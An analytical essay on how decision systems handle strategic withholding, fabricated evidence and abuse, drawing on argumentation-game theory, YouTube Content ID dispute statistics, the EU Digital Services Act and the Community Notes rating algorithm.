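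The judge also has to know that the evidence exists. Suppose 40% of students have no file history, and their claims deserve 0.5. Students with weak histories can now pretend to have none. Claims made without a history then deserve 0.4 on average. If the judge gives them all 0.4, students who hide weak histories gain 0.2 and students who have no history lose 0.1. A harsher judge could give them all 0.2, which would remove the gain from hiding but leave students without histories 0.3 below what they deserve. Milgrom mentions concealment that the buyer can't detect but does not analyse it.

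He does analyse a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. Most participants in the stick game reasoned similarly when a contestant showed them a weak stick.

Milgrom sets aside another possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. He thinks it unreasonable to expect a buyer to ignore precise information. But a company can easily build a program that ignores evidence, and applicants would then have no reason to send any.

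### The incentive argument for monotonicity

The reasons for monotonicity in the bail cases were about error and fairness. Monotonicity also matters because it affects what people submit. Nobody gains by hiding favourable evidence if it never hurts their case. A judge who violates monotonicity rewards people for withholding evidence in their favour.

Suppose a judge uses the simple line-up model and convicts when guilt is more than 90% probable. Two or three unanimous identifications are enough to convict, but with five the probability falls to 80%. A prosecutor with ten witnesses will therefore call only two. The judge's distrust of unanimity then protects a suspect only if the prosecutor calls the others too, out of honesty or carelessness.

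*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a general version of this result. For any rule f that accepts or refuses people who can withhold information, there is a rule f′ that gives each person the best verdict she could get under f by withholding. If everyone withholds skilfully, the two rules produce the same verdicts, but under f′ nobody needs to withhold anything. In the line-up, f′ convicts on two or more identifications, so it satisfies monotonicity. The judge's distrust of unanimity can have an effect only if the prosecutor cannot choose the witnesses, for instance because the police must report every witness's response.

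The argument applies only to hiding supporting evidence. Monotonicity does not prevent people from fabricating evidence, and they still have a motive to hide unfavourable evidence, because revealing it can only lower the verdict or leave it unchanged.

### Applicants who leave out bad scores

Krishnaswamy and colleagues study cases where people hide unfavourable evidence. For example, many American colleges accept either the SAT or the ACT as an admission test. Some applicants take both and report only the better result, and the college can't distinguish them from applicants who took only one.

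In their example, each score is high or low. The college wants to accept someone who reports only a high score on the second test, but to refuse someone with a low score on the first and a high score on the second. This rule satisfies monotonicity, because a higher score never hurts, but the second applicant can get in by hiding her low score. The college must therefore accept both or refuse both. With the probabilities in the example, it makes fewer mistakes by refusing both, so it turns away even an honest applicant who took only the second test and scored high.

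They call a rule truthful if withholding never helps:

f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x′ is x with some information withheld

Here f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. This condition is stronger than monotonicity because the rule must treat a missing item at least as harshly as the worst value it could have had, much as Milgrom's sceptical buyer does.

One of their methods adapts logistic regression, a standard technique that adds up weighted features and accepts anyone whose total is high enough. The method codes every feature as a number that is at least 0, allows no negative weights, and counts a withheld feature as 0, so withholding can never raise the total. Debt, which counts against an applicant, can be coded as some maximum minus the amount owed. An applicant who withholds her debts then gets the same 0 as someone who owes the maximum.

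Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested this on credit records from four countries, after deleting a fifth of the values at random to imitate innocent gaps. For comparison, they used ordinary logistic regression, with each gap filled by the average or most common value. An applicant whose debts are worse than average gains by hiding them when gaps are filled this way. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions when the programs used all the features and first sorted numbers into ranges. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

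| Records | Ordinary, nothing hidden | Ordinary, applicants hide data | Truthful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9 | 72.3 | 80.5 |
| Germany | 65.9 | 55.4 | 65.3 |
| Poland | 78.3 | 50.3 | 77.3 |
| Taiwan | 69.7 | 50.1 | 66.7 |

The truthful method loses between 0.4 and 3 percentage points of accuracy when everybody is honest, but prevents a much larger loss when they aren't. The middle column is a worst case, because the simulated applicants knew exactly how the program worked and hid whatever would hurt their chances. The method also depended on how the researchers prepared the data. When they didn't sort the values into ranges, its accuracy was only 60.7% on the Polish records and 58.8% on the Taiwanese ones.

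These averages also don't show who is harmed. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, whom they compare to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. They consider this partly unavoidable, since if one applicant could get in without reporting anything, everyone could.

### A game of revealing arguments

In a dispute, whether an argument helps someone also depends on what the others say. In *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, Rahwan and Larson (2008) studied this using abstract argumentation frameworks, a simpler kind of argument graph that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. Each framework is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. It has no scores or support links, so one argument can help another only by attacking its attackers.

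The judge in their model accepts a set of arguments called the grounded extension, and can find it as follows:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Set all of these aside and repeat with the rest. When every remaining argument has a remaining attacker, reject them all.

A set S defends an argument if S attacks all of that argument's attackers, and F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. Starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly until nothing changes gives the grounded extension. This standard is cautious, because if two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, the judge accepts neither.

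In the revelation game, each party has a set of arguments it can make. All parties simultaneously reveal as many of their arguments as they like. The judge then pools the revealed arguments and computes the grounded extension. The game is strategy-proof if no party can do better by withholding arguments, whatever the others reveal.

Rahwan and Larson assumed that parties want the judge to accept as many of their arguments as possible. That may describe politicians who lose face whenever an argument fails, but most people in a dispute care about one conclusion. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé therefore assumed in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (2009) that each party has a single focal argument it wants the judge to accept.

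In their example, four arguments form a chain in which each attacks the next. The content here is invented.

| Argument | Who can make it | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The detector judged all my earlier essays correctly | Student | The expert's argument |
| AI detectors are unreliable | Expert | The detector's score |
| The detector gave this essay a score of 100% | University | The student's claim |
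| I wrote this essay myself | Student | Nothing |

If everyone reveals everything, the judge accepts the argument about the earlier essays and rejects the expert's. The detector's score then stands, and the student loses. If he leaves out his earlier essays, everything he submits is still true, but nothing attacks the expert's argument. The judge therefore accepts that argument, rejects the detector's score and accepts that the student wrote the essay.

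The same tactic works with graded strengths. If all four arguments have a base score of 0.8, DF-QuAD gives the student's claim a strength of 0.26 when he reveals everything and 0.67 when he hides the first argument. With a cut-off of 0.5, hiding it changes the verdict from false to true.

### When honesty is the best strategy

Rahwan and colleagues prove that the game is strategy-proof if none of a party's arguments indirectly defeats its focal argument. One argument indirectly defeats another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. In the example, three attacks lead from the student's remark about his earlier essays to his claim. The proof uses the fact that a new argument can remove an accepted one from the grounded extension only if such a path leads from the new argument to the accepted one. A party that meets the condition can therefore reveal its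 arguments one by one without any of them removing its focal argument from the extension.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the student can also show that the detector's maker has withdrawn the score, the judge will reject the score whatever the expert says, and the student can safely mention his earlier essays. This example also casts doubt on Rahwan and Larson's claim, in the earlier paper, that a similar condition was necessary for their parties. Their proof covers only one graph. In this example, the judge accepts all three of the student's arguments whatever the others reveal, so even a student who wanted as many accepted as possible would have no reason to hide one.

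The condition is very demanding because a party's arguments include everything it could truthfully say, however damaging. A student who knows that he pasted two paragraphs from a chatbot has an argument against his own claim, so the guarantee doesn't cover him. It mostly covers people who know nothing that could hurt their case and so had little reason to hide anything.

Even an honest student may not know whether he meets the condition, because his two arguments conflict only through what the expert and the university say. The judge can't check the condition in advance either without knowing what each party is holding back. Maher (2016) says in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* that these results suggest such games are strategy-proof “only under very constraining conditions”.

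So far, the parties could hide arguments but not invent them. Rahwan and Larson assume that an external verifier checks whether a party could really make each argument, and removes anyone caught inventing one. Rahwan and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy even without a verifier if, in addition to the earlier condition, no argument that a party lacks indirectly defends its focal argument. An argument indirectly defends another if it leads to it through an even number of attacks. So each party must already have every argument that could defend its case. The student does not meet this condition, because he could make up the expert's findings. In most real disputes, someone could think of a helpful falsehood, so verification seems necessary.

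The first condition carries over to DF-QuAD if the graph has no loops. If every path from each of a party's arguments to its claim contains an even number of attacks, all its arguments are pro. Freedman and colleagues' proof then extends to graphs with several paths because every path affects the claim's strength in the same direction, so hiding one of these arguments can never strengthen the claim.

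But with graded strengths, a party can gain by hiding an argument even where it would gain nothing under the grounded extension. In the example with the withdrawn score, suppose all five arguments have a base score of 0.8. The student's claim has a strength of 0.69 if he reveals everything and 0.77 if he hides the remark about his earlier essays. The verdict is true either way, but he would hide the remark if a higher strength brought him a better rank, as it might when treatments or job candidates are ranked.

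### Whether manipulation is too hard to compute

Choosing what to reveal can be difficult. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) shows that, in a game where two players take turns and don't know each other's arguments, deciding what to play at each turn is NP-complete. So no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Maher asks whether such difficulty could discourage corruption. In his version, players take turns adding arguments, and each move must achieve the player's current aim. Choosing a move is again NP-complete when the judge uses the grounded extension. A player who has learned all of her opponent's arguments through espionage may want a strategy that is certain to win, but deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder still. Colluding with the opponent to fix the outcome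 while appearing to play normally is between the two in difficulty. Maher calls the game resistant to corruption because exploiting the secret information is harder than playing honestly.

Suppose one player wants the judge to accept argument A. Her opponent has two arguments that attack A, but she can answer only one of them. If he is colluding with her, he presents the one she can answer and withholds the other. The judge sees what looks like an ordinary exchange and accepts A.

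The protection seems weak in practice, because these results concern the worst cases as disputes grow. Someone with 20 arguments has 1,048,576 possible selections, and a computer can quickly work out the grounded extension for each. The difficulty also affects honest players, who must choose their moves too.

If the graph is a tree scored with DF-QuAD, a party can choose which arguments to reveal without a search, because it does best by revealing all its pro arguments and hiding all its con arguments.

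### Restricting arguments instead of people

Rahwan and colleagues get their guarantees by limiting which arguments a party can have, whoever the party is. This suggests that a contestable system could admit everyone and control what they submit. Permissioned contribution and trust weighting wouldn't have helped in the essay example, because all three participants might have excellent records and submit only true statements.

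Giving both sides access to the same records would be more useful. The university may well have the student's earlier essays and their detector scores. If it can submit them itself, the student gains nothing by leaving them out. Similarly, a bank can ask every applicant for the same statement of debts and count a refusal against the applicant. This is fair only if people who can't get the statement have another way to prove the same thing.

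Checking each argument before it counts would guard against fabricated arguments and let a newcomer with good evidence take part immediately. The verifier in Rahwan and Larson's model eventually excludes people, but only for inventing arguments. Some arguments are much easier to check than others. A university can examine a file history in an afternoon, but to check the claim that AI detectors are unreliable, it has to look at which detectors and which kinds of writing the studies covered. If a system admitted only what it could check quickly, it might accept the detector's score and exclude the best argument against it.

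## Copyright claims on YouTube, and limits on who may complain

Copyright claims are hard to check quickly. Infringement depends on who owns the music or film in a video, what licences exist and whether an exception such as fair use applies. YouTube says it can't determine any of these. Instead, it restricts who may use Content ID, its automated system for finding copyrighted material, and lets uploaders object afterwards.

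### From a match to a lawsuit

Copyright owners supply recordings and films, called reference files, and YouTube's Content ID system compares every new upload with them. As YouTube's *How Content ID works* explains, a match automatically produces a claim. Depending on the owner's settings, the claim blocks the video, puts advertisements on it or only tracks how many people watch it. Owners chose advertisements for more than 90% of claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, a news article about YouTube's latest Copyright Transparency Report.

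The software checks only whether the video contains the same material as the reference file, and relies on the file's supplier to state who owns that material. YouTube's report for late 2023 describes a news channel that uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover and ended up making claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA. The software had presumably matched the footage correctly, but the channel had no right to claim it.

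Someone who asks YouTube to remove a video must first consider whether fair use or a similar copyright exception applies, according to YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request*. When Content ID makes a claim automatically, nobody considers this unless the uploader objects.

An uploader can object in three stages. If the claimant misses a deadline, the uploader wins.

| Uploader's step | What the claimant can do | Deadline |
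|---|---|---|
| Dispute | Release the claim, reinstate it or request the video's removal | 30 days |
| Appeal | Release the claim or request the video's removal | 7 days |
| Counter notification, after a removal | Show that legal action has begun | 10 business days |

The claimant, not YouTube, decides the first two stages, the dispute and the appeal. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* justifies this on the grounds that each stage demands more of the claimant than the last. She can reject a dispute with a click, but to reject an appeal she must make a formal legal request, and to keep the video down after a counter notification she must go to court or start a similar legal action. Some uploaders whose videos are blocked can skip the dispute and begin with an appeal.

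The uploader's risks also increase. If the claimant makes a valid removal request, the uploader's channel gets a copyright strike, and she can lose the channel if it gets enough strikes. The claimant can delay the removal by seven days, which gives the uploader time to avoid the strike by cancelling her appeal or deleting the video. But YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* warns that if she cancels, she can't appeal against the same claim again. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* says that she must provide her legal name, home or business address and telephone number in a counter notification. YouTube sends the notice to the claimant, which may worry an uploader whose video criticised the claimant.

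Waiting to dispute a claim can also cost an uploader money. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, if she disputes a claim within five days, YouTube holds the video's revenue from the start of the claim and later pays it to whoever wins. If she disputes it later, YouTube holds only the revenue from the day of the dispute onward. An uploader who spends two weeks getting legal advice may lose two weeks of revenue even if she wins.

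A successful dispute releases only the uploader's own video. If the reference file is faulty, removing it releases every claim based on it, much as one correction in ArgEval changed the advice for many patients. YouTube has a team that looks for such files and asks their owners to review them. If an owner doesn't reply, YouTube removes the file.

### What a low dispute rate can show

Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them (0.51%) and won 67.42% of those disputes, or about 8.7 million. That is about one successful dispute for every 290 claims.

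Dispute figures can support opposite conclusions. YouTube treats a dispute rate below 1% as a sign that the system works. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* took the 3.7 million disputes in the first half of 2021 as evidence that YouTube was blocking too much.

We can't tell from the dispute rate alone how many claims are wrong. If every successful dispute concerned a wrong claim, the 2025 figures would fit a system in which 1% of claims are wrong and uploaders successfully dispute about a third of those. They would fit equally well if 10% of claims were wrong and uploaders successfully disputed one in 29 of them. Because people with good grounds are more likely to object, the success rate doesn't imply that two-thirds of all claims are wrong.

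Many uploaders have innocent reasons not to dispute a claim, such as knowing that the music belongs to somebody else or not caring about advertisements on a holiday video. Others may be afraid to. Pixel Envy's *YouTube's Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes a white paper in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that creators depend so heavily on YouTube that they let it take their revenue, or edit lawful videos repeatedly, to avoid endangering their accounts. Commenting separately on YouTube's 2021 figures, EFF adds that dissatisfied users can't make themselves heard by leaving, because they have nowhere comparable to go.

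Uploaders' behaviour after losing a dispute gives some indirect evidence about their fear of strikes. Claimants rejected 1.4 million disputes over claims from the second half of 2023, and uploaders appealed against only 6% of those rejections. Claimants answered 81,833 appeals with a removal request, including appeals from uploaders who had skipped the dispute stage. In 84% of these cases, the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. Some of these uploaders must have had weak cases. Others may have had good ones but decided that a single video was not worth a strike, and the figures don't distinguish between the two groups.

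Uploaders who persisted won 54% of their appeals in the late 2023 figures and 75% in 2025. Only 10,698 claims reached the last stage in 2025, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, so at most about a hundred of the 2.5 billion claims went to court.

This also limits what we can infer from the 67% success rate. An uploader wins a dispute when the claimant releases the claim or fails to answer in time, and loses when the claimant stands by it. A company with millions of claims may let one expire because it isn't worth an employee's time, and it may reject a sound objection because it wants the revenue. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* cites the 60% success rate from early 2021 as evidence that claimants don't automatically reject objections. That seems right, but the rate doesn't measure how often their answers are correct.

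Measuring Content ID's accuracy requires uploads whose copyright status is already known, so for *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert posted several thousand private videos containing music and recorded which ones it claimed. Content ID claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. They describe the technology as advanced and attribute the errors mainly to the rules about who may use it.

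The share of claims that are wrong also depends on what people upload, so it may differ from the first figure of 45%. If 9,500 of 10,000 videos contained music that Content ID should claim, then at these rates it would make 5,225 correct claims and 225 wrong ones, so about 4% of its claims would be wrong. If only half of the videos contained such music, 45% of the claims would be wrong. Nobody knows what proportion of videos actually contain such music, but even 4% is eight times the share of claims that uploaders dispute.

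### Abuse through open and restricted routes

YouTube limits Content ID to copyright owners who hold exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that people often upload to the site. In 2025, 7,626 owners had access, and the 4,454 who used it accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. Anyone can ask for a video's removal through a public web form, and 295,531 people and organisations did so.

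YouTube also offers two routes between these extremes. The Copyright Match Tool finds copies of a user's videos and lets the user request their removal. In late 2022, YouTube offered it to more than 2.5 million channels, which qualified by belonging to its programme for paid creators or by having a short history of removal requests. The Enterprise Webform is a restricted version of the public form, meant for organisations that send many requests.

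| Route | Requests judged abusive | Requests invalid for other reasons | Removals that uploaders contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | 6.17% | 6.48% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 0.96% | 4.04% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | 0.00% | 1.34% | 1.5% |

YouTube counts a request as abusive if its reviewers think someone deliberately made a false copyright claim. For example, a creator might try to remove a rival's video, a company might try to suppress criticism, or a person might pretend to have made a video first. In its 2025 report, YouTube again put the abuse rate for its public form at more than 6%, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools.

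YouTube concludes that it must limit access to powerful tools to prevent abuse, but a low rate of abuse on a restricted route doesn't show that the restriction reduced total abuse. The rate can reflect who applied. A film studio, for example, has lawyers and a reputation, and it probably wouldn't impersonate a celebrity even if it had to use the public form. Some people who want to silence a critic may also use the public form because the other routes are closed to them.

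Unlike the public form, the Copyright Match Tool starts from a copy that the software has found, so it is much less useful to someone who wants to remove a rival's original video. Some of its advantage over the public form may come from this check on the request rather than from vetting the person who makes it.

A change within one tool is better evidence. YouTube gave more people access to the Copyright Match Tool in October 2021. In the first half of that year, according to Plagiarism Today, YouTube judged 0.14% of requests made through the tool abusive. By late 2023 the rate was 0.96%, even though the rate for the public form had fallen from over 8% to about 6%. The rise is consistent with wider access letting in more abuse, but these are only two measurements more than two years apart, and YouTube may have become better at detecting abuse through the tool.

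Even after the increase, the Copyright Match Tool's abuse rate was less than a sixth of the public form's, though millions of channels were eligible to use it. If limits on access do explain the difference, most of the benefit may come from a light requirement such as a short record of honest requests, which is much easier to acquire than a large catalogue.

The second weakness in YouTube's argument is that YouTube is measuring its own tools. It defines abuse by intention, which its reviewers have to guess. They may also find it easier to suspect a stranger with a new email address than a record company that YouTube works with every day. The rate at which uploaders contest removals doesn't depend on the reviewers, and it is also highest for the public form. But uploaders may be more reluctant to challenge a large company than to challenge a stranger.

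YouTube's report for late 2023 gives no abuse rate for Content ID, the most restricted tool, but attributes invalid claims there to partners who unintentionally supply poor reference files. Bechtold and colleagues blame the excessive claims in their test on "copyright trolls", people who claim rights they don't have. If they are right, vetting has not stopped dishonest claimants from using Content ID, directly or indirectly.

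Vetting does not explain all the differences in how often uploaders object. Approved owners can also claim videos by hand when the software misses them, but only if they have advanced knowledge of Content ID, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims in 2024 and 0.54% of automatic ones. Vetted owners made both kinds of claim, but uploaders disputed them about twice as often when no automatic match supported them. This may be because manual claims involve harder cases.

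The better argument for restricting Content ID is that each mistake can do more damage than one made through the public form. A false request through the form affects one video or a handful, and YouTube can reject it before it takes effect, whereas a false reference file can generate thousands of claims before anybody looks at it. On the 2025 figures, the form received at least 160,000 abusive requests, and Content ID would produce the same number if one claim in 15,000 were abusive. This argument does not depend on vetted people being ten times as honest.

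### European rules about complaints

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, also limits abuse, but it first gives people a right to complain. Under Article 20, a platform must let users challenge its decisions to remove or hide their content, suspend their accounts or stop them from earning money. Users have at least six months to complain, and complaining is free. Someone who reported illegal content can also complain if the platform refused to act, so the article covers more people than the GDPR's right to contest, which belongs to the person the automated decision is about.

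The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and the platform must not leave the decision to software alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform, though that body can't impose a binding settlement.

A Content ID dispute on its own fits this model badly, because the claimant answers it instead of YouTube. Article 20 concerns the platform's own decisions, and an uploader has a reasonable case for an answer from YouTube itself, because YouTube's software finds the match and YouTube blocks the video. YouTube could argue that the copyright owner chose to block it, much as the credit agency SCHUFA argued that banks made the decisions based on its scores. EU copyright law separately requires large video-sharing platforms to have people review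 disputed removals.

Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from organisations with "trusted flagger" status. A national regulator grants the status to applicants that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms and report accurately and objectively. They don't have to be independent of copyright owners, and the Act's introductory text mentions industry associations as possible applicants. Trusted flaggers must publish annual reports on their notices. A platform with evidence that a trusted flagger has sent many inaccurate notices must tell the regulator, which can investigate and withdraw the status.

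Unlike trust weighting, this gives a trusted flagger's report a faster decision but no extra weight as evidence. The platform still has to judge whether the content is illegal, so a newcomer with a sound complaint should get the same verdict as a trusted flagger, only later. A hurried moderator may still be more inclined to believe a trusted flagger, which the article can't prevent.

Article 23 requires a platform to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, and then to suspend the handling of their submissions for a reasonable time. The platform must assess each case separately, considering the number of unfounded submissions, their share of the person's total, how serious they were and, where possible, the person's intentions.

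Both the number and the share of baseless notices matter. Suppose one person sends 50 notices, of which 40 are baseless, while a company sends 10 million, of which 40,000 are baseless. The person is wrong 80% of the time and the company 0.4%, but the company does a thousand times as much damage. A rule based only on the share would never restrict the company, while a rule based only on the number would punish even careful senders if they sent enough notices.

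The word "manifestly" protects people who make honest mistakes. The Act's introductory text limits it to notices and complaints that a layperson could see were baseless without detailed analysis. The word also protects careful liars, because a false claim to own a song may look plausible. A suspended person may also return under another name, as the impersonators who use YouTube's form already do.

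The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse as a result, and how many suspensions they impose under Article 23. Google publishes reports on YouTube and its other large services in the EU twice a year. Reversals under Article 20 are more informative than Content ID's success rate in one respect, because the platform makes them rather than the opposing party. The platform still counts its own mistakes, although the Act also requires the largest services to pay for an independent audit every year.

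### Small creators and honest complainants

Bechtold and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that restricting access harms honest people. In their test, Content ID protected music from major record companies more effectively than music from independent ones. They attribute the difference mainly to YouTube's access policies. An independent musician may own her songs as clearly as a major company owns its catalogue, but a single album isn't enough to qualify her for direct access.

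YouTube replies that she doesn't need direct access to Content ID. She can use a service provider that manages claims for many clients, usually for a fee or a share of the revenue. She can also use the public form, or the Copyright Match Tool if she qualifies. In its first transparency report, YouTube says that flawed or conflicting ownership data can damage other owners' rights and interfere with lawful videos, so it expects Content ID users to invest in managing the system.

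This answers part of the objection. Some of the gap may also come from owners who decided that enforcement wasn't worthwhile, since a musician whose songs appear in ten videos a year has little to gain from it. But the public form and the Copyright Match Tool are for getting videos removed, so they don't help a musician who would rather leave a video up and earn money from it. Owners choose to do that with over 90% of Content ID claims.

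Service providers also weaken the vetting. YouTube approves the provider, and the provider decides which clients to accept and how carefully to check what they own. A dishonest person could submit a file they have no rights to through an approved company without passing YouTube's test. Stricter checks by providers would reduce this risk but also raise the price for honest musicians.

YouTube could instead admit more owners and restrict what a new reference file can do. An unknown musician might at first only see the videos that match her file, and a person could check her evidence of ownership before she claimed any revenue. YouTube could apply the same check to a large company's file when it suddenly matched thousands of older videos. That check would have given someone a chance to notice the NASA footage before the claims went out.

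Limits on complaints also affect uploaders. In its late 2023 figures, YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of counter notifications and rejected 75.8%. Some of those rejected gave an invalid reason, such as that the uploader had credited the copyright owner. Others lacked a required detail, such as an address. An uploader with a good fair-use argument could fail this check because she didn't know how to state it or was afraid to give her address.

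The check does spare claimants going to court over objections with no legal basis. YouTube could keep that benefit and lose fewer good objections by telling people exactly what was missing and letting them try again. It could also withhold an uploader's address until the claimant showed he was ready to sue.

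## Community Notes, and how contributors earn the right to take part

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, gives rights to people with a good record of judging other people's contributions, whereas YouTube gives its strongest copyright tool, Content ID, to companies that own a lot of popular material. Volunteer contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context to it. Other contributors rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and an algorithm uses the ratings to determine whether the note appears beneath the post for everyone on X. Contributors can therefore contest a post by writing a note, and contest each other's notes by rating them. X publishes the algorithm's code and data, so outsiders can test it much more thoroughly than they can test Content ID.

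### How contributors earn and lose rights

The entry rules that Twitter (now X) set out in 2022 required contributors to have an account at least six months old, a verified phone number from a trusted American carrier, and no recent violations of the site's rules. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the age and phone requirements still applied in 2026.

New contributors can rate notes but can't write them until their Rating Impact, which starts at zero, reaches five. According to Social Media Today, the score depends on how often their ratings help to identify notes that end up as Helpful or Not Helpful. A contributor who repeatedly writes Not Helpful notes loses points and may be unable to write for a while. X first applied the rule only to newcomers. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes X's announcement that average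 quality had risen so much that existing contributors would have to meet the same standard.

A contributor's record also affects whether her ratings count. Community Notes documentation from 2024 describes a second round of scoring, which includes only people who have made at least ten ratings and have a helpfulness score of at least 0.66. This resembles trust weighting in an argument graph, except that the only weights are 0 and 1. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as requiring about two-thirds of a person's ratings to match the algorithm's verdicts. *Auditing the Auditors* adds that a Not Helpful verdict can count against both the note's author and the raters who supported the note. Someone who is often right when most people are wrong could therefore lose her influence.

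### Why agreement across viewpoints counts for more than numbers

The algorithm treats Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0, and predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall tendency of contributors to rate notes as helpful.
- iᵤ, the rater's intercept, measures how generous this rater is.
- iₙ, the note's intercept, measures how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. This is the note's score.
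- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, the model expects a higher rating, and if they have opposite signs, a lower one.

Nobody enters these numbers. The algorithm looks for the values that best fit the ratings, and it penalises large values. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the quantity it minimises, added up over all ratings:

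(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as large, the model attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible. Notes get a high score only when a shared viewpoint doesn't explain their approval. The basic rule shows a note if its score is above 0.40 and classes it as Not Helpful if its score is below −0.05.

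On a graph of one note's ratings, each rater is a point, with her viewpoint on the horizontal axis and her rating, minus μ and her generosity, on the vertical axis. The algorithm finds the line that best fits these points. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint factor, and its height where viewpoint is zero is the note's score. The score therefore estimates what somebody with no leaning would think of the note.

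The ratings in this table are invented. Each rater's position is either −0.5 or 0.5. μ and every rater's intercept are set to 0.17, which Selvam and colleagues use as a typical value for both. Each note has 70 ratings, about the average in their data.

| Ratings | Share Helpful | Score | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 Helpful from one side, 7 Not Helpful from the other | 90% | 0.19 | No |
| 70 Helpful from one side | 100% | 0.28 | No |
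| 30 Helpful and 5 Not Helpful from each side | 86% | 0.45 | Yes |
| 35 Helpful from each side | 100% | 0.57 | Yes |

Extra Helpful ratings from people who share a viewpoint hardly help a note. With these penalties, any number of Helpful ratings from people at −0.5 would leave the score below 0.30, too low for the note to be shown. This differs from DF-QuAD, where nine weak arguments were enough to flood a graph.

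The algorithm accounts for only one dimension of disagreement, which in practice usually corresponds to political orientation. People who differ in politics but share some other bias therefore count as independent. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one dimension to avoid overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. Agreement between left and right also doesn't make a note true, though it seems to be a decent guide. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

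### Whether a favourable rating can lower the score

The scoring rule doesn't satisfy monotonicity, because an extra Helpful rating can lower a note's score. Suppose 35 people at −0.5 rate a note Helpful and 35 people at 0.5 rate it Not Helpful, which gives it a score of 0.139. The line is so steep that it predicts a rating above the maximum from somebody at −1. If that person rates the note Helpful, the rating is still below the prediction, so it pulls that end of the line down and the score falls to 0.135.

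Selvam and colleagues also prove that a Not Helpful rating can raise a note's score. The note with 70 Helpful ratings from people at −0.5 has a score of 0.28. A Not Helpful rating from someone at −1 raises it to 0.33, whereas a Helpful rating from the same person would have raised it only to 0.29. The Not Helpful rating pulls down the far end of the line, which tilts the line and raises its height at zero. In effect, because the note doesn't appeal to everyone on that side, the model attributes more of the other 70 people's approval to the note itself.

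One could defend that inference much as one can defend distrusting a unanimous line-up. But a contributor who marks a note Not Helpful is trying to oppose it and would hardly expect her rating to help it. Selvam and colleagues call such cases rare and the property undesirable. The property would matter less in this example because X also requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side before it shows a note.

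Both examples hold the estimates of each rater's viewpoint and generosity fixed, as Selvam and colleagues do in their proof. In the real system, a new rating also changes those estimates, and through them the scores of other notes. No one seems to have published a test of how often ratings backfire after the whole model is refitted. Researchers could run one on X's open data by changing one rating at a time and rerunning the algorithm.

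### Small groups of dishonest raters

Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. Some of these people rated most notes honestly but marked down notes that deserved to be shown. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the algorithm published none of the deserving notes, only unhelpful ones.

Other simulated groups suppressed only notes that leaned a particular way. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed all the deserving notes they targeted and had almost no effect on the rest. The share of targeted notes that got published fell from around 20% to around 1%. A group needed between 5% and 19% of all raters to suppress nine in ten of its targets, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

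These small percentages can still represent large groups. The real data contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 people. A much smaller group might be enough where few people rate, such as in a less common language. The simulated raters also recognised deserving notes without error, which real raters couldn't do.

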